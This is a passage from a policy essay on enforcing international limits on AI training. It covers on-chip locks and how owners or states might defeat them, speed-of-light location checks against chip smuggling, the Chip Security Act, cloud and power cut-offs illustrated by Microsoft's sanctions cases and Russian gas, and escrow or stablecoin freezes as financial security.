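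| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only after several governments sign; limits on networking built into the chip |

A basic licence check that builds on Nvidia's existing security features might be feasible in the near term. Every on-chip lock meant to withstand a determined owner falls into the bottom two rows. These are one author's ratings, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret.

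Ansari then asked which mechanisms would suit rules within one country, a deal between two states, a treaty among many states, and self-regulation by companies. A domestic regulator can do much of its work with existing mechanisms. A treaty would rely heavily on proof of training, on-chip counting, guarantee processors and off-switches, all of which still need research.

This mismatch arises because no company controls a government's access to its own chips. Inside a country, the regulator can give orders to a cloud company, which already records its customers' use for billing and fraud detection and can shut them out. Commercial demand hasn't solved the problem either. Cloud customers want protection from other users of the same machines, and Nvidia built the H100's security features for that purpose. Few buyers would pay extra for a chip that can be locked against them.

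The mismatch is only partial, because inspectors can already visit data centres and Ansari considers inspection well suited to a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses inspection. It would let each side see much of what the other was doing, but it would not physically stop anyone.

### Companies, armed groups and states

Ansari argues that whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on who attacks it. A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for weaknesses in the software, which signed firmware and similar protections can in principle address. Against such a company, the lock only has to make evasion cost more than compliance, which is fairly easy because the company also risks lawsuits and fines.

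A well-funded non-state group, operating in a country that tolerates it, could physically attack selected chips with equipment anyone can buy. Ansari thinks small security blocks would be especially exposed to such a group. A guarantee processor would do better, because its designers could concentrate the defences around one enclosure.

Researchers with physical access to commercial secure hardware have defeated it cheaply, and Intel has replied that such attacks are outside the scope of its products' protection. Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, as taking the same view of sophisticated physical attacks in general. This position is reasonable for a company that sells to cloud providers, who keep their machines behind locked doors and guards. But it is inadequate for a treaty, because the party the lock has to restrain controls the doors and guards.

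A state has laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. But the work is slow and must be done one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for thousands of chips. A hundred unlocked chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need more than 30 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but they could still run a few copies of a finished model, which is the small-scale use that worries Barnett.

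Ansari sees a greater danger in someone secretly adding a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip from that production run would carry it. An accidental design flaw could have the same effect if one state discovered it and kept quiet. Either would let one side escape the locks while the other stayed bound, the risk that makes Aarne and Petrie cautious about hard locks.

For states, Ansari would settle for chips that reveal tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections. That is a sensible standard for secret cheating, but a state willing to break an agreement openly may accept being detected. Other states would then have a warning, but they would have to respond by means other than the lock, perhaps sanctions or force.

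### The chips already in use

Chips sold before a lock is invented would lack it, even if the lock were perfect. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would need about 4 more years to spread widely enough. By this estimate, if work began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread enough between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

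Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years for adding the changes to all leading chip designs. They then use data from the research institute Epoch AI to calculate that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. The calculation depends on the world's stock of chips continuing to grow quickly. If growth slowed, old chips would make up a large share of the stock for longer.

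Old chips that are "no longer useful for frontier development" would still work, and their owners could use them to run finished models or train smaller ones. A treaty aimed only at the most powerful models might allow this, but if the treaty were meant to keep every model below a fixed level of danger, its enforcers would have to find and guard the old chips.

The delay also matters because governments can insist on locks only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, this advantage erodes by about 2032, as training spreads over scattered machines and countries under export controls build their own factories. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036. The dates are rough, but they leave little or no room for a late start.

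Adding devices to existing machines would be quicker. A guarantee processor might fit into a spare slot in a server or replace the network card. New firmware might make some existing chips require periodic permission. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large data centres by 2027, partly because developers may keep using the facilities they build between 2025 and 2030 for years.

These shortcuts sacrifice some security. An attacker can separate an added device from its chip more easily than a circuit built into the chip, and somebody with physical access can sometimes get around the protections on firmware. The company that made the component also has to help by signing the firmware. Above all, somebody has to install the device or the update, which is impossible on a chip that nobody can find.

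### Finding missing chips

Smugglers have moved advanced chips in large numbers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes two cases. The New York Times found a market vendor in the Chinese city of Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million. Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

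*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it "indisputable" that chips reach unauthorised countries, including China, but gives the exact volume as unknown. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, has few resources for following chips through chains of resellers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, available on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that recent criminal cases "raise serious questions" about the company's compliance.

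The most promising way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China.

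An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can look farther away than it is but never nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as hard to fool. The method is much less precise than satellite positioning but precise enough for export controls, which depend mostly on the country a chip is in. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

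That figure covers only the servers and their upkeep. A working system also needs people to know where each chip should be, update the records after every resale, and investigate chips that don't respond. Such a chip may have been smuggled, or its owner may have switched it off.

CSET compared the available methods on accuracy, security, whether regulators could verify the result, and how often they could repeat the check. It favours signal checks through a central system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. In a companion analysis, CSET finds signal checks more cost-effective than inspections. It would have a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and make a single body responsible for knowing where every chip belongs.

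CSET is lukewarm about tracking overall. Tracking would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial", but it also has significant shortcomings that CSET thinks the debate has neglected. That assessment seems fair, because a location check helps someone find out that a chip has gone missing, but a smuggled chip still works as well as before. The check locks the chip only if the chip slows down or stops when its location can't be verified.

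### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require companies to track the advanced AI chips they export, but not to build in a lock. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the Commerce Department would have to make companies check the chips' locations or monitor inventories. Companies might comply through inspections, written statements of the chips' locations, or signal checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also says the text rules out a compulsory kill switch.

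In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add the bill and two other measures on chip exports to the annual defence act. China's government denounced the three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One companion bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

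Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills on 3 December 2026. Politico called the endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence act. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed that act, so the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but not yet in force.

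The industry has disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Several websites later reported that Nvidia had privately said tracking was feasible, but the story comes from a single interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) only summarise that report.

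Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but Nvidia's own products support his account. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. A few days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers containing the company's chips into China.

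Nvidia seems confident about tracking, which is much easier than building an off-switch that a chip's owner can't disable. Foster wants to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence, and he now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. This would be offline licensing imposed by one country on all buyers of its chips, and foreign governments would object to it as strongly as Nvidia and China have already objected to kill switches.

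### The cryptography underneath

Licences, location checks and guarantee processors depend on digital signatures. Without them, a chip can't tell a real licence from a forged one. Anyone who found a quick way to produce signatures without the secret key could write licences for every chip that used the same method. This would be worse than a physical attack, which takes effort on each chip and may leave marks on the enclosure. Forgery could also let a computer in a permitted country answer a location check on behalf of a chip somewhere else. If a guarantee processor accepted a forged update, the forger could change the rules on a rival's chips.

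On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased AI models, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

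The announcement does not show that anyone can forge a chip licence. Petrie's security blocks check signatures with ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves. Since the companies named no algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA. A mathematical weakness may also be far from a practical way to forge signatures. Nobody has yet put these locks into production, so their designers can still choose a different method.

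The discovery strengthens the case against building a single method permanently into a chip. Ansari had already warned that when a cryptographic method in hardware becomes obsolete, the only remedy may be to replace the hardware. A website can change its method with a software update, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Petrie's blocks could not be updated this way, because both the public key and the circuit that checks signatures are part of the silicon. If new chips take about four years to spread, someone able to forge signatures could keep old ones unlocked for most of that time.

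An update could switch a guarantee processor to a new signature method, as long as it was installed before anyone could forge the update's signature. Using post-quantum signatures from the start would be safer, but they are much longer than elliptic-curve signatures, and Ansari already considers the space in Petrie's blocks tight. A cautious designer might require two unrelated kinds of signature on every licence, so that a forger would have to break both.

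## Cutting off cloud access and electricity

A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer without any special circuit in the chips. It keeps the machines in its own building, so it can cancel the customer's login and stop any running jobs. The customer also loses access to its stored files, which may include the weights of a half-trained model. The customer's engineers never touch the hardware, so they can't attack this lock the way a chip's owner could.

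Cloud companies can learn a good deal about each customer's work from the usage records they keep for billing. Ansari notes that these records cover chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. Researchers have trained software on this kind of data to tell AI training from other work, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software still works when a customer disguises the job. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal limit, without reading the customer's data or code.

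But each provider sees only its own machines. If one company refuses a customer, the customer can split the work among several others or rent in another country, and nobody tracks the total. Chips the customer owns don't appear in any provider's records.

A government can close some of these gaps at home by giving every provider the same order. Meduza's *Russian data center operators to be required to disconnect 'non-priority clients'* (2026) describes a ministry proposal of this kind. Russian data centres would have to cut off less important customers to keep the 10% capacity reserve that a presidential decree requires. This is harder across borders, as three cases involving Microsoft show.

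### Three customers of Microsoft

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Anyone in the United States who supplies technology to a sanctioned person risks up to twenty years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, from the news site Justice Info. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported that by mid-May Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

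People still dispute who closed the account. Microsoft says that it was in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it never suspended its services to the court itself. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British members of parliament in February 2026 that the decision was the court's. One of them objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and that Khan lost his access as a result. Milward replied, "We did," and added that the court can switch its own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, transcript, 2026). Either way, the American government got the account closed without having access to it, because it could threaten people who did.

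The court then began to prepare for a wider cut-off. Its staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to leave. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). Replacing the office software would solve only part of the problem, because the prosecutor's office also used American cloud services to store and analyse evidence. In early 2026 the court was still working with Microsoft.

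In September 2026 the court decided to stop using all information systems owned by companies under American jurisdiction, according to *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), a report by the Russian trade publication CNews. Switching to European suppliers only partly solved the problem. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court amid fears of American sanctions. A supplier in another jurisdiction helps only if it can safely ignore the government behind the cut-off.

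On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate against us" (Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). American companies have six months to end their business with the court. *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (IANS, 2026) explains that the delay is meant to leave time for a diplomatic settlement. By the deadline in April 2027, the court will have had almost two years to find other suppliers since the news of Khan's email.

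Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost its services much faster, but got them back. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. By 28 July Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara complained that it could no longer reach its own data, though it had paid for its licences in full, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It sued in Delhi, and the court issued notice that day. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025).

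In this case a company based in America applied European sanctions to a customer in India, and the customer could challenge the cut-off in an Indian court. A provider that operates in many countries can face conflicting demands, and may obey whichever government or court can hurt it most. The cut-off also seems to have done less damage than the sanctions' effect on shipping. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the refinery's reduced output to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

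In the third case, Microsoft acted on its own terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, the company's president, told employees that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records. They had not looked at the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get.

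Within days of the article, while the review was still under way, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre that held them. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to later Guardian reporting reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft could close an account in moments but took seven weeks to decide to do so, and by then the unit had probably saved what it most wanted to keep.

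An AI developer under investigation could copy its weights elsewhere in the same way. A provider can prevent this by acting without warning, but then it may cut off an innocent customer who has had no chance to reply. As a compromise, it could freeze large data transfers during the investigation. Even if the developer had copied its weights, it would need another cluster to continue training, and there are far fewer of those than email providers. A cut-off should therefore do more lasting harm to somebody training a large model than it did to any of Microsoft's three customers.

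### Where someone can cut the power

A developer that owns its chips still has to buy or generate electricity. Grid power travels from a generating station over high-voltage lines to a substation, then through circuit breakers and a meter to the building. A grid operator can cut it at any of these points, but cutting a distant line would black out whole neighbourhoods. Opening the breaker that serves a single site affects only that site. Large data centres often have their own substations, so they are relatively easy to disconnect without cutting power to others.

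The power company may also be the first to notice a large cluster, but Ansari warns that electricity use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false alarm rate. Smaller training runs may not stand out at all. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. This is an average of 150 kilowatts, well under 1% of what a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws.

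Texas law requires some large electricity users to allow remote disconnection, though its purpose is to manage grid emergencies. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers users that draw 75 megawatts or more at one site. Those that connect after 2025, with some exceptions for critical industries, need equipment that lets the utility reduce or cut their supply when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. The law also provides for large users with enough backup generation to switch to it, or reduce their demand, when the grid is in trouble.

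The Texas law protects other customers from a shortage of electricity. It does not allow anyone to disconnect a data centre because of what it computes, but the equipment would work just as well for that if a later law allowed it. That law would need a much lower threshold, because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws about 25 megawatts before cooling, and the Texas rules for large users would not cover it on its own.

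On-site generators weaken the lock further. Data centres commonly have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that then take over. When a Texan data centre switches to its generators in an emergency, the grid gets the relief it needs but the chips keep running, so cutting off grid power may do nothing to limit AI.

However, generators need fuel. At 25 megawatts, the 20,000 chips use 600 megawatt-hours a day. If a diesel generator produces about 3.8 kilowatt-hours per litre, that takes almost 160,000 litres, or roughly five road tankers, a day during a training run. A government could easily stop the tankers. Gas turbines avoid the daily deliveries but depend on a pipeline. In July 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI won permission to run 15 gas turbines, with a combined capacity of about 247 megawatts, for its data centre in Memphis. To cut off such a site, the authorities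 would have to shut off its gas as well as its grid power. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but they take up a lot of land.

These measures don't help much against small clusters. Sixteen H100 chips, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would draw about 20 kilowatts at the same power per chip, which a generator on a trailer could supply.

Cutting off electricity is harder between rival states, because each government controls its own grid. Barnett suggests that if states stopped trusting the monitors on their chips, they could as a last resort switch the chips off or physically disconnect them, and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Disconnected chips would be much easier to check than working ones, but their owners would lose all the income from running existing models, and a state that kept chips in secret military data centres might not let anyone see them.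 Each state would also be locking its own chips, and could undo this by expelling the inspectors.

### Russia's gas as leverage

One state can cut off another's energy directly when the supply crosses a border. Russia could do this to Europe through its pipelines, which carried about 140 billion cubic metres of gas to the European Union in 2021. Russia supplied around 45% of the Union's gas imports that year, including gas that came by ship.

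In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian state gas company Gazprom stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria because they refused to pay in roubles. It cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, then stopped it completely at the end of August. Gazprom blamed faulty turbines, but European governments called the cuts blackmail. In September, explosions wrecked the pipeline, so Russia could no longer offer to reopen it quickly.

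Pipeline deliveries of Russian gas to Europe fell to about 60 billion cubic metres in 2022, some 80 billion less than the year before. Gazprom withheld most of the missing gas, although the war and decisions by Poland and Ukraine also closed some routes. The wholesale price of gas in Europe rose from around €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to briefly more than €300 in August 2022. By January 2023, European governments, including Britain's, had set aside about €650 billion to protect households and companies from high energy prices, according to the Brussels research institute Bruegel. That sum overstates the cost of the cut-off, because prices had begun to rise in 2021, before the invasion.

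Europe made up for the lost gas by importing liquefied gas from the United States and other countries and by using less. Gas consumption in the EU fell by about 13% in 2022, partly because the weather was mild and factories cut production. Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas when the war began and opened its first in December 2022. By 2023, Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 15%. Prices had also fallen far, but they were still well above their old level.

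Russia had caused great harm, yet European governments went on arming Ukraine. Gazprom lost most of its best market and reported a loss of 629 billion roubles for 2023, its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Some European countries kept buying Russian gas by pipeline and others bought more of it in liquefied form, but in December 2025 the EU's governments and parliament agreed to end the remaining imports by late 2027.

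### How a lock wears out

The court and the European Union each began to replace a supply after somebody had used it against them. Replacement was slow and expensive, so the lock did real harm for a time, but it also gave the target a reason to prevent another. An American government that wants to use software against the court in 2027 has less to withdraw than in early 2025.

Khan's disconnection increased European fears of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. In November 2025 the German software company SAP agreed with Microsoft to keep Microsoft's cloud services running for certain government clients even if a foreign government tried to cut them off, Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reported. The Swiss government began testing openDesk as a replacement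 for Microsoft's software, according to Kobie's *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial* (2026). Neither Switzerland nor SAP's clients had lost any service.

Microsoft has a commercial reason to weaken its own lock. Milward told the British committee that a company which willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. He offered legal protection in American courts and a version of Azure that can run for a time without a connection to Microsoft. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced more tools for disconnected use and gave customers more control over their encryption keys. Each customer that accepts such an offer moves some way from renting its computing towards owning it.

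The evidence for this pattern is limited to a few famous disputes, which may not be typical. Nayara got its old service back, and a short interruption may not justify switching providers. Prepaid electricity meters often cut people off, yet most households buy more credit, because they know the rule in advance and can restore the supply themselves at a modest price. Customers probably leave fastest when a cut-off seems political, they can't predict it and nothing they are willing to do would end it.

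A lock also loses its effect sooner when the resource is easier to replace. Khan could open a new email account almost at once, the court needed more than a year to replace its office software, and Europe took about two years to replace most of its Russian gas. Replacing advanced chips would probably take longer, since so few companies can make them. A lock on compute may therefore still work after being used once, particularly if the cut-off is brief and follows a rule that both sides accepted beforehand.

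An agreement could also keep the lock effective for longer by limiting substitutes for rented compute and imported energy. If two states relied on being able to cut off each other's supply, each would want to know how many chips the other owned and how much generating capacity it had beside its data centres. Without limits on these, a careful government would start building its own supply as soon as it signed, and the lock might be useless before anyone needed it.

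## Money: what a deposit or a frozen account can secure

A government could place a deposit in escrow as security for an agreement on AI. It may also keep money in foreign accounts, which other governments can freeze without its consent. Either way, breaking an agreement becomes more expensive, but the owner of the chips is still physically able to train a forbidden model on them.

### How a program can hold a deposit

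Two rivals who don't trust the same bank or court to hold their deposits might trust a program that both can read. A *blockchain* is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain, with no bank in charge. Each owner of coins on it has a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can move the coins. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the American appeals judge Willett (2024) describes a *smart contract* as a program on the blockchain that can receive coins and pay them out automatically when someone meets its conditions.

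Suppose two AI developers agree that neither will start a training run above 10²⁶ operations for a year. A programmed escrow could then work like this:

1. The developers agree on the code and publish it on the blockchain. It names both developers, three inspectors and a deadline.
2. Each developer sends its deposit to the program's address. From then on, the developer's own key cannot move the money.
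3. The inspectors visit the data centres and check their records during the year.
4. If a developer breaks the limit, at least two inspectors sign a report with their keys and send it to the program, which checks the signatures.
5. The program pays the offender's deposit to the other developer. If no valid report arrives by the deadline, both deposits go back to their owners.

The program can check a signature but not what happens inside a data centre, so it relies on the inspectors for that. Programmers call such an outside source of information an *oracle*. If two of the inspectors lie, take a bribe or give in to threats, the program pays the wrong developer. The administrator of a tenancy deposit scheme can at least hold the money during a dispute.

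The outcome also depends on what the code does when no report arrives. In this example, a developer that keeps the inspectors out until the deadline gets its money back. The code could instead return a deposit only if the inspectors certify good behaviour, but then a developer could profit by stopping the inspectors from reporting on its rival. Sending forfeited money to the rival also gives it a reason to bribe the inspectors. The code could destroy the money, but then the injured side would get no compensation.

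The advantage of a deposit over an ordinary contract is that the offender has already handed over the money, so it can't delay payment, hide its assets or ignore a foreign judgment.

A freeze needs no such consent. Whoever has custody of the money, or can give orders to the custodian, can later bar the owner from using it. Banks can do this, and so can *securities depositories*, which record who owns shares and bonds and collect the payments due on them. Companies that issue digital tokens often can too.

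| Arrangement | Who can stop the money from moving? | Did the owner agree to the terms? | What happens to the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed escrow | The program | Yes, beforehand | It goes back to the owner or to whoever the code names |
| Bank freeze | The bank, usually on government or court orders | No | It stays in the owner's account |
| Depository freeze | The depository, on government orders | No | It stays on the depository's books, where it may earn interest |
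| Token freeze | The company that issued the token | Only by choosing a token with that feature | It stays at the owner's address, unless the issuer can cancel and replace it |

To take frozen money for good, a government usually needs a further legal decision, which may be much harder to get than the freeze.

### Programs that nobody can stop

Governments can order a bank to release or block a deposit, but some programs that hold deposits have no operator who could be given such an order. The best-known example is Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's own coin), and receives a secret code. Anyone with the code can later withdraw the same amount to a new address. If many people use the program at once, outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

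The United States Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because the law lets it block only "property", which has to be something a person can own.

The developers of Tornado Cash could originally change its main programs. In 2020 they gave up this ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty of the programs could never be changed again. Willett, who wrote the court's opinion, reasoned that nobody could own these programs because nobody could control them or keep anyone else from using them. He also noted that the sanctions had not prevented the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

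The law firm BCLP notes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that the court's reasoning would probably not apply where an organisation keeps some control over its program, as many do. Congress could also change the law, as Willett acknowledged. Governments can still pursue people. Dutch police arrested one of the developers of Tornado Cash, and American prosecutors charged two others.

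The programs kept running while the sanctions were in force, and they would have kept running even if the Treasury had won in court. This could appeal to two hostile states, since neither could recover its deposit by pressuring a bank. But nobody could correct a mistake in the code or reverse a payment made after a false report.

The designers could let a committee amend the program, but the committee would then be a custodian, and governments could pressure its members. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes a similar problem for developers in the United States. Some legislation requires their programs to be open to amendment, which may expose those programs to sanctions again.

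Even an unalterable program depends on the people who run its blockchain. In 2016 a hacker took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund run by a smart contract, and most of Ethereum's users switched to a new version of the blockchain that gave the money back. Ethereum was then a year old, and its users would probably find it much harder to agree on this today. But they or their governments might try if the deposit were large enough.

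### Tokens with an issuer

The money in an escrow may be easier to freeze than the escrow itself. A *stablecoin* is a token that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. As Daodu (2026) explains in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, each company controls a blacklist built into the programs that record who owns its tokens. Once Tether blacklists an address, the owner can no longer move the USDT there but can still move any other coins at that address.

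On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korea. Tether and Circle used their blacklists to freeze some of the money. AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026) reported the day after the theft that Tether had frozen nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that Tether acted within 37 minutes. It also cites figures from the analysis firm Elliptic, which show that issuers and one blockchain's emergency council had stopped about 44% of the stolen money by early November. By comparison, the exchange Bybit recovered only about 3% of the $1.5 billion stolen from it in 2025.

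None of the 18,270 stolen bitcoins, worth about $1.4 billion at the time, were among the frozen assets. Bitcoin has no issuer and therefore no blacklist. The thieves seem to have understood this. In one set of trades they swapped $325 million of USDT for about $285 million of ether, according to the newsletter *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (2026), by crypto research regulation lab. Ether also has no issuer, and the thieves gave up 12% of the value to get out of Tether's reach. By 7 November they had also turned about $175 million into bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026).

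The emergency council belongs to Arbitrum, a faster network built on top of Ethereum. Nine of its twelve members can change the network's software without warning. They changed it briefly to move 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens away from the thieves without the thieves' key. Basis Desk reports that 79 of 83 such networks give users no time to withdraw before a change takes effect. Two states that put a deposit on one of these networks would be trusting its council.

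Tether also freezes tokens routinely. In July 2026 it froze the USDT in 131 wallets after an update to American sanctions (NewsBTC's *Tether Freezes USDT in 131 TRON Wallets Under Updated OFAC Sanctions*, 2026). Later that month it froze $131 million at four addresses that the American government links to Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard (InternetUA's *Tether заморозила пов’язані з Іраном $131 млн*, 2026). On 9 November it blocked five more addresses, which held 24.35 million USDT (EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT*, 2026).

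The Iranian case matters most for agreements between states. Iran's central bank had the secret keys to its tokens, but a private company stopped it from spending them. A state at odds with the United States would be unwise to deposit a dollar stablecoin, because Washington could have the escrow's address blacklisted. A deposit in ether would avoid this danger, but its value could change a lot before the agreement ended.

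A freeze stops money from moving but doesn't settle who gets it. Tether can cancel frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim, and it has returned about $1.2 billion this way after earlier crimes. Circle's program can't do this. An Abu Dhabi court has ordered 18 companies to keep the stolen Binance tokens locked, according to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026). On 22 November, $2.85 billion was still frozen and another $2.35 billion was in wallets linked to the thieves, and Binance would not confirm how much it had recovered (Radar Digital's *Binance hack*, 2026).

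Binance is also pursuing the stolen bitcoin with court orders and is sending notice of them through bitcoin transactions, as Thompson (2026) describes in *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*. The thieves can ignore the notices, but the orders may still make the coins harder to spend because regulated exchanges that receive them can't ignore the notices as easily.

### What a lender can take

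Even a perfect freeze or escrow covers only some assets, and what the other party keeps may be worth more. Ordinary loans have the same problem. A borrower's skill cannot serve as security, because nobody can legally pledge to work for a lender for life (Bolton, Wang and Yang 2014, *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management*). Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, worked out how much a lender can expect to get back in that case.

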